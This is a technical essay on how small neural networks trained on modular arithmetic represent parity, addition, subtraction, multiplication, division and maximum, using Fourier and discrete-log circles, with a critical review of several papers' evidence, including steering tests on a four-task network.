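A network can handle the exception at 0 by setting its threshold slightly above zero. For P = 7, any threshold between 0 and 0.43 puts all seven numbers on the correct side. Alternatively, the network can tilt the reading axis by 90/P degrees towards the point for 0. The reading then becomes (−1)^a sin(π(2a + 1)/(2P)), which has the correct sign for every a, including 0. The small cosine term in the expansion above produces this tilt, which is only 0.6 degrees at P = 149.

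So a single direction at a single frequency classifies every remainder as even or odd, and in that sense Yudin's statement is correct. The missing 19% of the power affects the signal's strength. At P = 149, the top-frequency part of the expansion equals 1.27 at a = 74 but only 0.013 at a = 0, although the true value is 1 in both cases. The signal is weak near both ends of the range, at numbers such as 0, 1, 147 and 148. A network could compensate with large weights, which weight decay penalises, or by adding some lower frequencies.

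A strong top frequency in a trained embedding can therefore mean two things. The network may have placed the numbers on a circle, or it may have stored an even/odd flag along one direction. The expansion suggests how to tell them apart. A flag would leave a tail at the neighbouring frequencies in the ratio 1 to 1/9 to 1/25. All its cosine and sine vectors would also lie along the same line, and at P = 149 and k = 74 the sine vector would be about 95 times as long as the cosine vector. On a circle, those two vectors are perpendicular and equal in length.

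### The product that parity shares with addition

Addition as described in the previous section needs both the sine and cosine axes. If the sum is 1 modulo 7 and the network scores the candidates at k = 3 using only the sine coordinates, the right answer scores 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.19, but the answer 3 scores higher, at 0.43 × 0.97 = 0.42. Adding the products of the cosines raises the right answer's score to 1.00 and the score of 3 to only 0.62.

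A proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) constructs a network for addition modulo an odd prime P in which each hidden unit can have any nonzero frequency, so the units could all have the top one. If their phases are drawn uniformly from the whole circle, the probability that the network adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of units grows. These units read the plane at every angle, whereas parity needs only one. Some trained addition networks also use the top frequency. The 23-number network of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports two-layer networks, trained on every input pair of a generalised modular addition task, in which all the nontrivial frequencies occurred about equally often.

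The overlap between the tasks begins with the inputs, since both can use the sine coordinates of a and b at the top frequency. It extends to a step of the calculation. Write θa and θb for the two angles. Multiplying the sine coordinates gives

sin θa × sin θb = (−1)^(a+b) sin(πa/P) sin(πb/P).

When neither number is 0, the last two factors are positive, so the product is positive if a + b is even and negative if it is odd. The same product appears in the identity that a network uses to add:

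cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb.

All the ways of getting a remainder of 5 modulo 7, ignoring order, show how this works out at k = 3.

| Pair | Ordinary sum | cos θa cos θb | sin θa sin θb | cos(θa + θb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 5 | 5, odd | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 1 + 4 | 5, odd | 0.20 | −0.42 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 3 | 5, odd | −0.14 | −0.76 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 6 | 12, even | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

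The product of the sines is negative for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, whose ordinary sums are odd, and positive for 6 + 6, whose ordinary sum is even. It is zero for 0 + 5, so its sign doesn't indicate parity there. When P = 149, this problem affects the 297 of 22,201 ordered pairs that contain a 0. The tilted axis removes it.

A feed-forward layer can find the sign of a product without computing the product exactly. For any two numbers x and y, |x + y| − |x − y| has the same sign as xy, and its size is twice the smaller of |x| and |y|. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, one for positive and one for negative inputs, so four units are enough. The task is simpler with a perfect even/odd flag, because the two flags add up to ±2 when the parities agree and to 0 when they differ.

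This derivation shows only that parity and addition can share inputs and a product. Training might produce separate units for each task, or a parity circuit that doesn't use the circles.

### Wrapping round destroys parity

The product is available only before the network completes the addition. All four rows in the table above end with the same cosine, 0.62, and the same sine, because the finished sum is the point for 5 in every case. That point doesn't indicate whether the ordinary sum was 5 or 12.

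When the modulus P is odd, wrapping around flips parity because it subtracts an odd number. For example, 3 + 5 = 8 is even, but its remainder modulo 7 is 1, which is odd. Wrapping occurs whenever a + b is at least P, which happens for P(P − 1)/2 ordered pairs, or 11,026 of the 22,201 pairs when P = 149. A network that added correctly modulo 149 and then reported the parity of the remainder would therefore be right about the parity of a + b in only 11,175 cases, or 50.3%.

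A network could guess better by choosing the more common parity for each remainder. Modulo 7, a remainder of 5 comes from six ordered pairs that sum to 5 and one that sums to 12, so "odd" is the better guess. A remainder of 1 comes from two pairs that sum to 1 and five that sum to 8, so "even" is the better guess. At P = 149, this strategy would be right for 16,651 pairs, or 75%. To do better, the network needs more information about a and b than their modular sum.

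The information that disappears is the difference between the two inputs. Another trigonometric identity makes it visible:

sin θa sin θb = ½ [cos(θa − θb) − cos(θa + θb)].

The first cosine depends on a − b, while the second depends only on the modular sum. An ideal Clock network discards a − b once it has the angle of the sum, but the hidden units of trained addition networks usually still depend somewhat on a − b, so a probe might find parity in them.

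If a network uses the same direction for both answers in its last layer, it must still put different values along that direction for the two tasks. When adding 6 + 6 modulo 7, the network should place the sum at the point for 5, whose sine coordinate of +0.78 is on the odd side of zero. For parity, the answer is even, so the value should be negative.

### Parity of two numbers and parity of a string

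Machine-learning papers more often use "parity" for a task on strings of bits, in which the network must decide whether the number of 1s is odd. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), a paper on grokking, uses a version in which only a few chosen bits count. For three relevant bits, it gives one construction with six hidden units and another with four. The smaller one codes each bit as +1 or −1 and adds up the three values. The parity alternates as the total rises from −3 to 3 in steps of 2. The trained networks did not learn this solution.

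Alternating signs also solve the task for longer strings. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a hand-built transformer in which each position in the string carries a cosine that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network counts the 1s by averaging over the string, marks the position whose number equals the count, and tests whether that position is even or odd. The signs alternate exactly because positions in a string never wrap around at an odd number.

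The difficulty there comes from length. Chiang and Cholak draw on a result by Hahn that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks as 1/n, although it always changes the right answer. On long strings, their basic construction is therefore correct but gives the right answer a probability barely above one half. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, can fix this, but in practice they could not train a transformer to solve the task. This difficulty does not arise for two numbers below 149, because the input has a fixed length and the network only has to learn which 75 of the 149 tokens are even and then combine two bits.

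*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) gives another hardness result. The task is to multiply the input x by a fixed secret number m, take the remainder modulo a prime P and find its parity. Multiplying by m rearranges the frequencies, so any of them could hold 81% of the power, depending on m. The paper proves that when P is large, the training gradient varies little with m, at most roughly in proportion to 1/√P, and so gives the network hardly any information about which function to learn. The classical proof for bit strings relies on parity functions being exactly uncorrelated with one another. The functions here are only approximately uncorrelated, and proving this is the core of the paper. The result matters for primes of the size used in cryptography, but in the two-number task P is small and the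 labels never change, so the highest frequency always holds the most power.

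## Which directions do subtraction, multiplication, division and maximum use?

Subtraction relies on the ordinary order of the numbers, as addition and parity do, and can use addition's circles unchanged. Multiplication and division need the same numbers in a different order around the circle. A network can find the larger of two numbers without adding angles.

### Subtraction reverses one angle

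Replacing b by −b leaves its cosine unchanged and flips the sign of its sine. The addition identities then become

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a − b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) − cos(wa) sin(wb).

With P = 7 and k = 1, the sum for 3 − 5 is (−0.22, −0.97), the point for 5. This is correct because 3 − 5 = −2, and −2 and 5 differ by 7. The planes, the products and the scoring step are the same as for addition.

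Gromov gives a formula for weights that solve any task of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo P, and subtraction is the case g(b) = −b. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for sums with coefficients. For 2a + b, each hidden unit's wave in a has twice the frequency of its wave in b, and a coefficient of −1 reverses the wave.

Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of its inputs. The answer to 5 − 3 is 2, at (−0.22, 0.97), while the answer to 3 − 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). Swapping the inputs always keeps the cosine and flips the sign of the sine, so only the sine distinguishes a − b from b − a.

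*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) found an asymmetry of this kind in one-layer transformers with P = 97. The subtraction network's embedding resembled that of an addition network, with a few strong frequencies. But in the matrix from the MLP's hidden units to the logits, the cosines were stronger than the sines, and the logits depended on a and b in different ways. The network must also use sines, since cosines alone would give a − b and b − a the same score.

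Furuta and colleagues also froze parts of a trained network and trained the remaining parts on another operation. A frozen embedding from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa. Frozen middle layers (everything except the embedding and unembedding) transferred badly. With middle layers from subtraction, the network learned none of the three operations tested, and with those from addition or multiplication, it could not learn subtraction. They infer that the algorithms for addition and subtraction differ significantly.

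One of their results weakens that inference. Subtraction's middle layers failed even when the new task was also subtraction, so the test can fail for reasons other than a difference in algorithm. The input format may be one of them. Their transformer had no position markers, and the input ended with b, so the network could tell the two numbers apart only because b came last. Middle layers that depend on this difference may be harder to reuse.

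### Multiplication adds exponents

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. The cycle then restarts at 3⁶ = 1. A number whose powers do this is called a generator, and the exponent that produces a given number is that number's discrete logarithm, or log. Multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, 3 and 4 have logs 1 and 4, which add up to 5, so their product is 3⁵ = 5, the same as the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

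The exponents wrap around at 6 instead of 7. For 4 × 5, the logs add up to 9, which wraps to 3, and both 3³ and 20 leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

| a | Log of a | Angle, k = 1 | Cosine | Sine | Cosine, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
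| 6 | 3 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1 |

A network can therefore multiply by placing each number a at the angle 2πk log(a)/(P − 1) and adding angles as before. The log frequency k is the number of turns the angle makes as the log runs from 0 to P − 1.

The number 0 has no log, because no power of 3 is a multiple of 7. In the formula of Doshi and colleagues, 0 has its own hidden unit, which responds only to a 0 in the input and raises only the score of the answer 0.

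The circle of logs has P − 1 points, an even number for every odd prime P. As a result, the log frequency (P − 1)/2 alternates exactly in sign, as the last column shows for P = 7, and the frequencies are not interchangeable, unlike those for addition modulo a prime. At k = 2, for instance, 1 and 6 share an angle because their logs are half a cycle apart, so a network that used only this frequency couldn't distinguish them.

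Trained networks arrange numbers by their discrete logs. Doshi and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 500 hidden units on half the multiplication table for P = 97. After the network grokked, they sorted its weights by discrete log, and the hidden units were periodic, as in their formula.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, did the same for a transformer, using the architecture and training settings that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. The modulus was 113, and the inputs were 1 to 112. With 3 as the generator, four log frequencies stood out in the embedding: 2, 8, 47 and 56. Nguyen used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the embedding was in a few frequencies. The coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. It was 0.58 in log order and 0.07 in ordinary order. Of the 512 hidden units, 496 had over 85%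 of their energy at a single log frequency, while none had that much at a single ordinary frequency.

The frequency 56 is half of 112, so it encodes the exact parity of the log along one direction. Only frequency 47 separates a from 113 − a, placing them on opposite sides of the circle. Their logs always differ by 56, because 3⁵⁶ = −1 modulo 113. At frequencies 2, 8 and 56, this difference is a whole number of turns, so the two numbers coincide.

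Nguyen reports that the method also appeared at ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each, and in about 80% of random seeds at P = 113. Nguyen gives these results only in the paper's conclusion, without the number of seeds or a description of what the other 20% learned. The paper reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network uses the four frequencies comes from inspecting its weights and activations.

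The change of order need not make multiplication harder to learn than addition, because the tokens have no order before training and a network has to find a suitable one for either operation. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformers took 0.69 times as many steps to grok multiplication as addition, and MLPs took 0.91 times as many.

### Why four frequencies can look like all of them

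By contrast, Furuta and colleagues had found that all ordinary frequencies were about equally strong in their multiplication network, in both the embedding and the output weights, with cosines stronger than sines. They concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies. Both observations can be true of the same kind of network, because a circle in log order is spread across all frequencies in the ordinary Fourier basis.

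For example, the last column of the table above shows a wave modulo 7 that has only one log frequency, 3, but equal strength at every ordinary frequency. Its values for the numbers 1 to 6 are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1, and its value for 0 can be set to 0. Its ordinary Fourier transform then has sine totals of 2.65 at frequencies 1 and 2 and −2.65 at frequency 3, and all three cosine totals are 0.

The general proof is short. Let χ(a) = e^(2πik log(a)/(P − 1)) for a nonzero log frequency k, with χ(0) = 0. This function is called a multiplicative character because χ(ma) = χ(m)χ(a). Its coefficient at the ordinary frequency m is

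c(m) = (1/P) Σ χ(a) e^(−2πima/P),

where the sum runs over all a. If m is not 0, then b = ma also runs through all the nonzero numbers, only in a different order. Writing a as b/m turns χ(a) into χ(b)/χ(m), so

c(m) = c(1)/χ(m).

Since χ(m) has length 1 for nonzero m, the coefficients at nonzero m all have the same size. The coefficient at m = 0 is zero because the values of χ sum to zero. By Parseval's identity, the squared sizes add up to (P − 1)/P, so each of the P − 1 nonzero frequencies has a squared size of 1/P, which is exactly 1/(P − 1) of the total power. This is known in number theory as the Gauss-sum identity.

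For a circle, whose cosine and sine vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the total power is spread exactly evenly across the ordinary frequencies. A single cosine in log order has a less even but still broad spectrum.

Random tables also have spread-out spectra, so we can't tell from a flat spectrum whether a network has a logarithmic code or no code at all. We also can't conclude from it that multiplication needs every frequency.

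Nguyen's measurements in ordinary order nearly match the flat prediction. By one measure, the strength was effectively shared among 52.7 of a possible 56 frequencies. The match isn't exact, partly because the transform treated the numbers as repeating after 112 steps instead of 113. Nguyen lists Doshi and colleagues among those who missed the sparse code by using the ordinary transform, but they had already reordered the weights by log in 2024.

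Searching for an order that makes a spectrum look sparse could produce false discoveries if any order were allowed. Here the choice is limited to the 48 generators for P = 113, and switching generators multiplies every log by a fixed number, which only permutes the log frequencies. The labels 2, 8 and 47 depend on the choice of 3 as generator, but the number of strong frequencies doesn't. Frequency 56 keeps its label for every generator.

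The same algebra may explain the cosine bias that Furuta and colleagues saw. The logs of a and P − a differ by (P − 1)/2. A wave of even log frequency completes a whole number of cycles over that distance, so it has the same value at a and P − a, and its ordinary expansion contains only cosines. A wave of odd log frequency has opposite values at the two numbers, so its expansion contains only sines. A network whose strongest log frequencies are mostly even would therefore show a bias towards cosines at all ordinary frequencies. Three of Nguyen's four key frequencies are even. Furuta and colleagues did not report their network's spectrum in log order, so this explanation is untested for that network.

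Their transfer results also fit the logarithmic account. A frozen embedding trained on addition hindered the learning of multiplication, as expected if it fixed the numbers in the wrong order. But with a new embedding and unembedding, frozen middle layers trained on either operation sped up the learning of the other. Layers that add angles can perform both operations if the embedding supplies the right angles.

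At P = 149, k = 74 labels different functions in the two bases. In ordinary order, it is the highest frequency, and one axis of its plane shows whether a is even. In log order, 74 is half of 148, so the wave alternates exactly between two values, needs only one direction and shows whether the log of a is even.

Whether a number is even gives no information about whether its log is even. For example, 1 is odd but its log, 0, is even. The numbers a and 149 − a have opposite parities, but their logs differ by 74 and so have the same parity. Exactly half of the even numbers from 1 to 148 therefore have an even log, and so do half of the odd ones. An overlap "at k = 74" between division and parity would mean nothing unless both used the same ordering of the numbers.

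### A division network and its hand-built copy

Division subtracts the logs that multiplication adds. Modulo 7, the logs of 3 and 5 are 1 and 5. Their difference, 1 − 5 = −4, wraps around to 2, so 3 ÷ 5 is 3² = 2. We can check this by multiplying 2 × 5, which leaves a remainder of 3. As with subtraction, the network needs the sine to tell a ÷ b from b ÷ a. For example, 5 ÷ 3 is 4, which has the same cosine as 2 in the table.

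Yudin's *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*, another self-published experiment, gives the most detailed account of such a network. The transformer had two layers and a 384-dimensional residual stream. Its accuracy stayed at chance for about 660 training steps and passed 95% at around step 960.

The 96 unembedding rows for possible answers formed circles when placed in log order. *A neural network learns division* shows a run whose two main log frequencies were 25 and 11. Neither shares a factor with 96, so each circle alone gives every answer its own position. The same circles appeared in the middle of the first feed-forward layer and in the residual stream at "=".

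However, the embedding had no circles and stayed close to its random starting values in this basis. Multiplying the embedding by the attention layer's value matrix, which determines what attention copies, produced a circular pattern, though a less complete one.

This is possible because the network has many more dimensions than tokens. About a hundred random vectors in 384 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, and a single matrix can map linearly independent vectors to any chosen points, including points on a circle in log order. The value matrix can therefore supply the order that the embedding lacks. Furuta and colleagues found that networks could learn addition, subtraction and multiplication with an embedding frozen at random values. Nguyen's multiplication network did have circles in its embedding, so the location of the circles varies between networks.

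To test this understanding, Yudin wrote the weights of a second network by hand. Its embedding places each number on a circle in log order, and its attention copies the coordinates of a and b to "=". The first feed-forward layer forms the products that subtraction uses, with logs in place of the numbers, and the unembedding compares the result with the point for each candidate answer. The network is correct on all 9,216 pairs of nonzero numbers.

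The hand-built network works perfectly even though it has circles in its embedding and the trained network doesn't. This weakens Yudin's argument that the script would have failed if the description of the trained network had been wrong about which parts contain the circles. The hand-built network's success proves that the logarithmic method works in this architecture, but only interventions on the trained network can provide evidence that it uses the same method.

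Yudin made three, all on the residual stream at the last layer:

| Intervention | Rate of predicted answers |
|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the average for another answer | 100% |
| Rotate it in the planes of the key frequencies | 96.7% |
| Add a scaled difference between two averages | about 50% |

Replacing the activation is the weakest test because it would succeed in any network that gives each answer its own cluster of activations, whatever the shape of the clusters. Rotation tests the circles directly. Rotating each plane by 2πKΔ/96, where K is the plane's frequency, should add Δ to the log of the answer, which multiplies the answer by the generator Δ times. The 96.7% figure is an average over five seeds and shifts of up to 48 steps, or half the circle, in either direction. It is good evidence that the unembedding reads answers by their angles, but it doesn't show how the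 earlier layers computed those angles.

The third method scales one difference vector to the desired shift and adds it. It worked for small shifts but became much less effective beyond four or five steps. Yudin attributes this to the straight line leaving the curve on which the activations lie. In the later four-task network, Yudin instead added the exact difference between the average activations for the old and new answers. This is also a straight-line move, but it worked for large shifts too, so the scaling seems to matter more than the straightness.

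### Composite moduli split the numbers into regions

The logarithmic method requires every nonzero number to have an inverse, which is true only when the modulus is prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so dividing 12 by 3 cannot recover the other factor. Numbers like 3 are called zero-divisors because multiplying them by some nonzero number gives 0, as 3 × 5 does modulo 15.

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case with a one-layer transformer and a modulus of 165, or 3 × 5 × 11. They grouped the numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165, which gives eight regions. The largest contains the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, and the smallest contains only 0.

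A form of division is still possible within each region. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one region, in which 6 acts as 1 because multiplying any of the four by 6 leaves it unchanged. Since 12 × 3 = 36, which has remainder 6 when divided by 15, 3 is a local inverse of 12. A network could first determine the region of the product and then use that region's circles to choose the answer.

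This guarantee holds only for square-free moduli, meaning moduli not divisible by any perfect square larger than 1. Modulo 4, for example, 2 is the only number in its region, but 2 × 2 = 0 is outside it, so the region is not closed under multiplication.

Chen and colleagues ordered each region of the trained embedding by its own generators. In the region of 80 numbers, eight of 79 frequencies accounted for 97% of the variation. In the region of 40 multiples of 3 that share no other factor with 165, seven of 39 frequencies accounted for about the same share. The regions also seem to reuse frequencies. Remainders modulo 5 and 11 identify each number in the region of multiples of 3, and remainders modulo 3 and 11 identify each number in the corresponding region of multiples of 5. In one hidden unit that Chen and colleagues show, both regions used the same frequencies for the remainder modulo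 11.

Attention seems to help sort inputs by region. One head's attention pattern changed in blocks that followed the regions, while the other three heads varied more finely within them. Chen and colleagues also fitted the logits with waves built from the local inverses. These waves explained 99% of the variation in a region with just two numbers. The fit was weakest, at 71%, in the region of 80, which contains most of the numbers and is the one to which the ordinary group method applies directly. Chen and colleagues call their evidence correlational and leave ablation and activation patching to future work.

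### Maximum copies one of its inputs

Taking the maximum of two numbers destroys more information than multiplying by a zero-divisor. If the maximum of 5 and b is 5, then b could be anything from 0 to 5. Maximum also depends on the size of the numbers, which has no meaning on a circle because P − 1 and 0 are neighbours. Adding angles therefore doesn't help, but the answer is always one of the inputs, so the network only has to select and copy it.

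Attention can do both, and Yudin attributes this method to the four-task network. To show that the method works, Yudin built a network by hand that computes the maximum for P = 97, using two layers and four attention heads. Its embedding places the numbers in ordinary order on circles of several frequencies. The attention score between "=" and a number increases with the number, so the larger input receives more weight. Attention then copies that input's cosines and sines to "=", and the unembedding scores the candidates as it does for addition.

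Attention weights depend exponentially on the attention scores. If the score rose by 5 for each step in size, an input of 5 would receive 148 times the weight of an input of 4, or about 99.3% of the total. Equal inputs receive equal weights, which doesn't affect the result because both carry the same number. With all (P − 1)/2 frequencies at equal strength, the larger number needs only more than half the weight to get the highest output score.

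Yudin ran the hand-built network on all 9,409 pairs. In the examples shown, the cosines at "=" after the first layer match those predicted for the larger input.

This construction uses the circles only to tell the 97 numbers apart, so any other code that kept them distinct would also work. The trained network appears to use a different code. For maximum, Yudin found only a curve, already present in the embedding, along which the numbers lie in order of size, and no circles in either ordinary or log order.

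## Do addition and parity share a direction when one network learns both?

The size curve for maximum comes from the four-task network, in which Yudin also reports that addition and parity share the top frequency, k = 74. They can share it in principle, since both tasks can use the same sine coordinates of a and b and the same product. The evidence that this network does consists of some pictures of its activations and an observation about when it learned each task.

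### The experiment

Yudin trained the network in May 2026 on division, addition, maximum and parity together, with P = 149. It has the same design as the earlier division network and about 4.8 million parameters. All four tasks use one unembedding, so the answer 1 to a sum and the answer 1 to a division are the same output class. Yudin trained it from five random starts on the same data, with weight decay 0.3. Every run reached at least 98% accuracy on all four tasks.

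The work is an unreviewed note self-published on a personal website, the second in a planned series of four. Yudin also provides notebooks, data files and a trained checkpoint that let anyone rerun the steering tests in a few minutes.

The network generalised on the tasks at very different times. Yudin also inspected the activations at nine points between the token embeddings and the final residual stream to find where each task's structure first appears.

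| Task | Mean step | Structure | Where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | about 250 | curve in order of size | token embeddings |
| Parity | about 2,800 | two points on one axis | "present from the start" |
| Division | about 4,200 | circle in log order | output of the first attention layer |
| Addition | about 5,300 | circle in ordinary order | embedding of b |

The embedding of b does not depend on a, so it can only hold b's own position on the circle, and the network still has to combine the two angles later. Yudin therefore goes too far in concluding from the last row that the network builds addition into its embeddings instead of assembling it across the layers.

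To check that the structures differ, Yudin projected each task's activations into the bases of the other tasks. Division's circle looked like noise in ordinary order, addition's looked like noise in log order, and the curve for maximum did not appear in a Fourier projection in either order. This is good evidence that one network can contain several codes, but the comparison covered only these three tasks and left out parity. Projecting parity's activations into addition's basis, and addition's onto parity's axis, would have directly tested whether the two share a direction.

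The hand-built networks for division and maximum don't test whether two tasks share a direction either, because each network performs only one task. Yudin treated addition and parity as simple cases that hardly needed hand-built networks.

### What Yudin claims and what Yudin measured

Yudin claims that addition and parity share the direction of the top frequency, which Yudin calls the Nyquist direction. According to Yudin, this direction is unavailable to addition early in training, when the network gives the same bit in answer to every parity question and is right half the time. Yudin says that once parity's two answers move apart along the direction, the network can also use it to build the rest of the ring for addition.

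For parity, Yudin plots the average final activation for each of the two answers every 200 steps, and the two points separate along a top-frequency axis. For addition, Yudin shows a ring. The note doesn't list addition's key frequencies, report how strong k = 74 is among them, or give the angle between the two tasks' directions. The claim that learning addition depended on learning parity first is an inference from the timing.

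Two points are also too few to identify a frequency. Any two points lie on a line, and a wave of any frequency, evaluated only at 0 and 1, gives just a pair of values. Two points therefore fit both Yudin's earlier note on division, which lists parity among the tasks whose geometry isn't Fourier, and the four-task note, which assigns parity exactly one Fourier mode.

### Did addition wait for parity?

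As evidence for the waiting, Yudin reports that the steps at which parity and addition generalise move together, "within a few hundred steps of each other" in every run. Taken literally, this conflicts with the table, where addition generalises about 2,500 steps after parity on average over the same five runs. Addition must therefore have come at least that late in at least one run.

Yudin may mean instead that the lag is nearly constant, so that a run that learns parity 1,000 steps late also learns addition about 1,000 steps late. Confirming this requires the step at which each run learned each task, but the note charts only means and standard deviations. Even a constant lag would be weak evidence for a shared direction, because some random starts may train faster on every task.

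In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) found similarly close timing without a parity task. Xu trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97, with a separate output matrix for each task. At a weight decay of 1.0, addition reached 90% accuracy on unseen examples at step 13,333 on average over three runs, and multiplication at step 13,133. The standard deviation between runs was more than 2,600 steps for each task, but Xu reports a delay of only 100 to 400 steps between the two tasks. Addition and multiplication need the numbers in different orders, so a shared top frequency can't explain the close timing.

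It is also not unusual for addition to generalise late. When Xu added a third task, x² + y², addition generalised after multiplication in 12 of 15 runs, at the same step in two, and before it in one. In the three runs with the strongest weight decay, the lags were 1,600, 3,300 and 12,600 steps. Because these lags vary so much, a constant lag between parity and addition would still be worth explaining. Yudin's runs also include division, which uses log order and should have no special tie to addition. If the lag between parity and addition varied much less from run to run than the lag between division and addition, that would be evidence for a link between parity and addition.

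Training times in these networks also depend on weight decay. Yudin reports that addition generalised 4.3 times faster with a weight decay of 0.3 than with 1.0, which would put it near step 23,000 at 1.0. In Xu's two-task networks, lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.3 instead more than doubled the time that addition took.

It's also unclear how an unsolved parity task could block a direction. The input includes a token for the operation, so the activation at "=" has to serve only one task at a time. During an addition, its value along the top-frequency direction is free. The tasks can get in each other's way only through weights they both use, such as the unembedding, and there an undecided parity task should exert little force. Suppose the network gives each bit a probability of one half, and that the activations for the two bits are the same on average. The training examples with answer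 0 and those with answer 1 then push each of the two output rows in opposite directions by equal amounts, and the pushes cancel. (This assumes that the network is also guessing on its training examples and hasn't memorised them.)

Even if the direction were blocked, addition could use 73 other frequencies, and none of the addition networks listed by Nanda and colleagues needed the highest one. The timing also fits the account poorly. If addition was held up until the direction became available around step 2,800, something else must explain why addition took another 2,500 steps, almost as long as parity had needed from the start.

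### Can the tasks be perpendicular and share a direction?

Yudin previewed the four-task results in the note on division and described the four structures as perpendicular, coexisting in one network without interfering. But Yudin describes addition and parity as coupled in the four-task note, and only division and maximum as independent. Read strictly, these descriptions contradict each other. If parity's axis lies in one of addition's Fourier planes, it can't be perpendicular to the space those planes span.

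They are compatible if "perpendicular" refers to an average. Suppose addition uses five planes, which makes ten directions, and parity's axis coincides with one of them. The axis has a cosine of 1 with that direction and 0 with each of the other nine. The average is 0.1, which looks nearly perpendicular even though the overlap is complete. Plots can also hide an overlap, because each of Yudin's panels shows only two leading directions for a task, and addition's leading directions could belong to some other frequency. The tasks may also overlap in the embedding but separate by the final layer.

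A direct measurement would take the difference between the average activations for parity's two answers and compute the fraction of its squared length that lies in addition's top-frequency plane. That fraction would be 100% if the difference lay entirely in the plane, and 2/384, or about 0.5%, on average for a random direction in 384 dimensions. A fairer baseline would use random directions within the part of the space where the activations vary, and would be higher.

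Random baselines can change a conclusion. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) measured distortion in the five key planes of an addition network and in 20 random planes. The key planes scored between 0.302 and 0.435, while the random planes typically scored around 0.70. But three random planes scored within the key planes' range, so a low score alone didn't identify a key plane.

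The overlap between the parity axis and the addition plane would have to be measured separately in each of the five runs. Yudin found that the shapes recur across random starts but are oriented differently in the 384 dimensions, so a parity axis from one run can't be compared with an addition plane from another. The amount of overlap within each run can still be compared across runs.

### What the steering tests show

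Yudin's most quantitative results come from steering. In each test, Yudin took an input that the network answered correctly, changed the activation after the last layer, and passed the result to the unembedding.

| Change to the activation | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace it with the average for another answer | 100% on all four tasks |
| Add the difference between the averages for the new and old answers | 97–100%, for shifts from −100 to +100 |
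| Scale up one short difference vector | fails almost at once, except on parity |
| Add a random vector as long as the one in the second test | about 1 in 149 |

Yudin calls the first test a sanity check. The second test adds the difference between two answers' averages to an activation. Any activation is the average for its answer plus a remainder, so this replaces the old average with the new one and leaves the remainder unchanged. The second test therefore differs from the first only in keeping the remainder, and it succeeds whenever the remainders are small compared with the gaps between the averages. Like the replacement test on the division network, it doesn't show whether the averages lie on circles.

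This may be even easier for parity. If shifting only alternates between the two answers, every even shift ends on the original answer, so the added vector is zero. About half of the shifts from −100 to +100 would then leave the activation unchanged.

None of the tests transfers anything between tasks. Yudin computed parity's averages from parity inputs and applied them to parity inputs, and did the same for addition. Both tests would give equally good results if the two tasks' vectors were perpendicular. They also don't identify a frequency, because the difference between parity's averages includes everything that distinguishes the two parity answers.

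One could test whether addition uses parity's direction by adding parity's vector during an addition. The answer might not change even if the direction is shared, because addition relies on several frequencies at once. In the division network from *Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), for example, steering at log frequency 11 alone produced the intended answer in only 1.7% of cases, whereas steering at all seven main frequencies did so in 95–100%.

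The logits are a more sensitive measure than the answer. Apart from a normalisation step, the unembedding is linear, so multiplying it by parity's difference vector gives the change in all 149 logits. If the vector acts through addition's top-frequency plane, the changes will follow a wave of frequency 74 across all the numbers. If only the logits for parity's two answers change, the vector only separates those two output classes. The published checkpoint is enough for this test. Yudin steered across tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, where probes fitted to addition also shifted answers about weekdays and months, but doesn't report a similar test for the four-task network.

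### The sharing might come from the labels

The tasks could also overlap because of how the experimenter numbered parity's answers. The unembedding has one row per output class, and the obvious way to code a bit is to use the rows for 0 and 1, which addition also uses for the remainders 0 and 1. Yudin's note doesn't specify the coding, but the training notebook should show it. If the answers are 0 and 1, parity depends on where addition's circles place those two numbers. Yudin doesn't discuss what follows, which is inferred from the geometry.

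The gap between the logits for 0 and 1 is the dot product of the activation with the difference between their rows, so it is at most the activation's length times the distance between the rows. On a circle of radius 1 with frequency k, the distance between the points for 0 and 1 is 2 sin(πk/P). At k = 74 this is 2.00, the circle's diameter. At k = 5 it is 0.21, so the network would need an activation almost ten times as long to get the same gap. Since weight decay penalises large values, training should favour frequencies that place 0 and 1 far apart.

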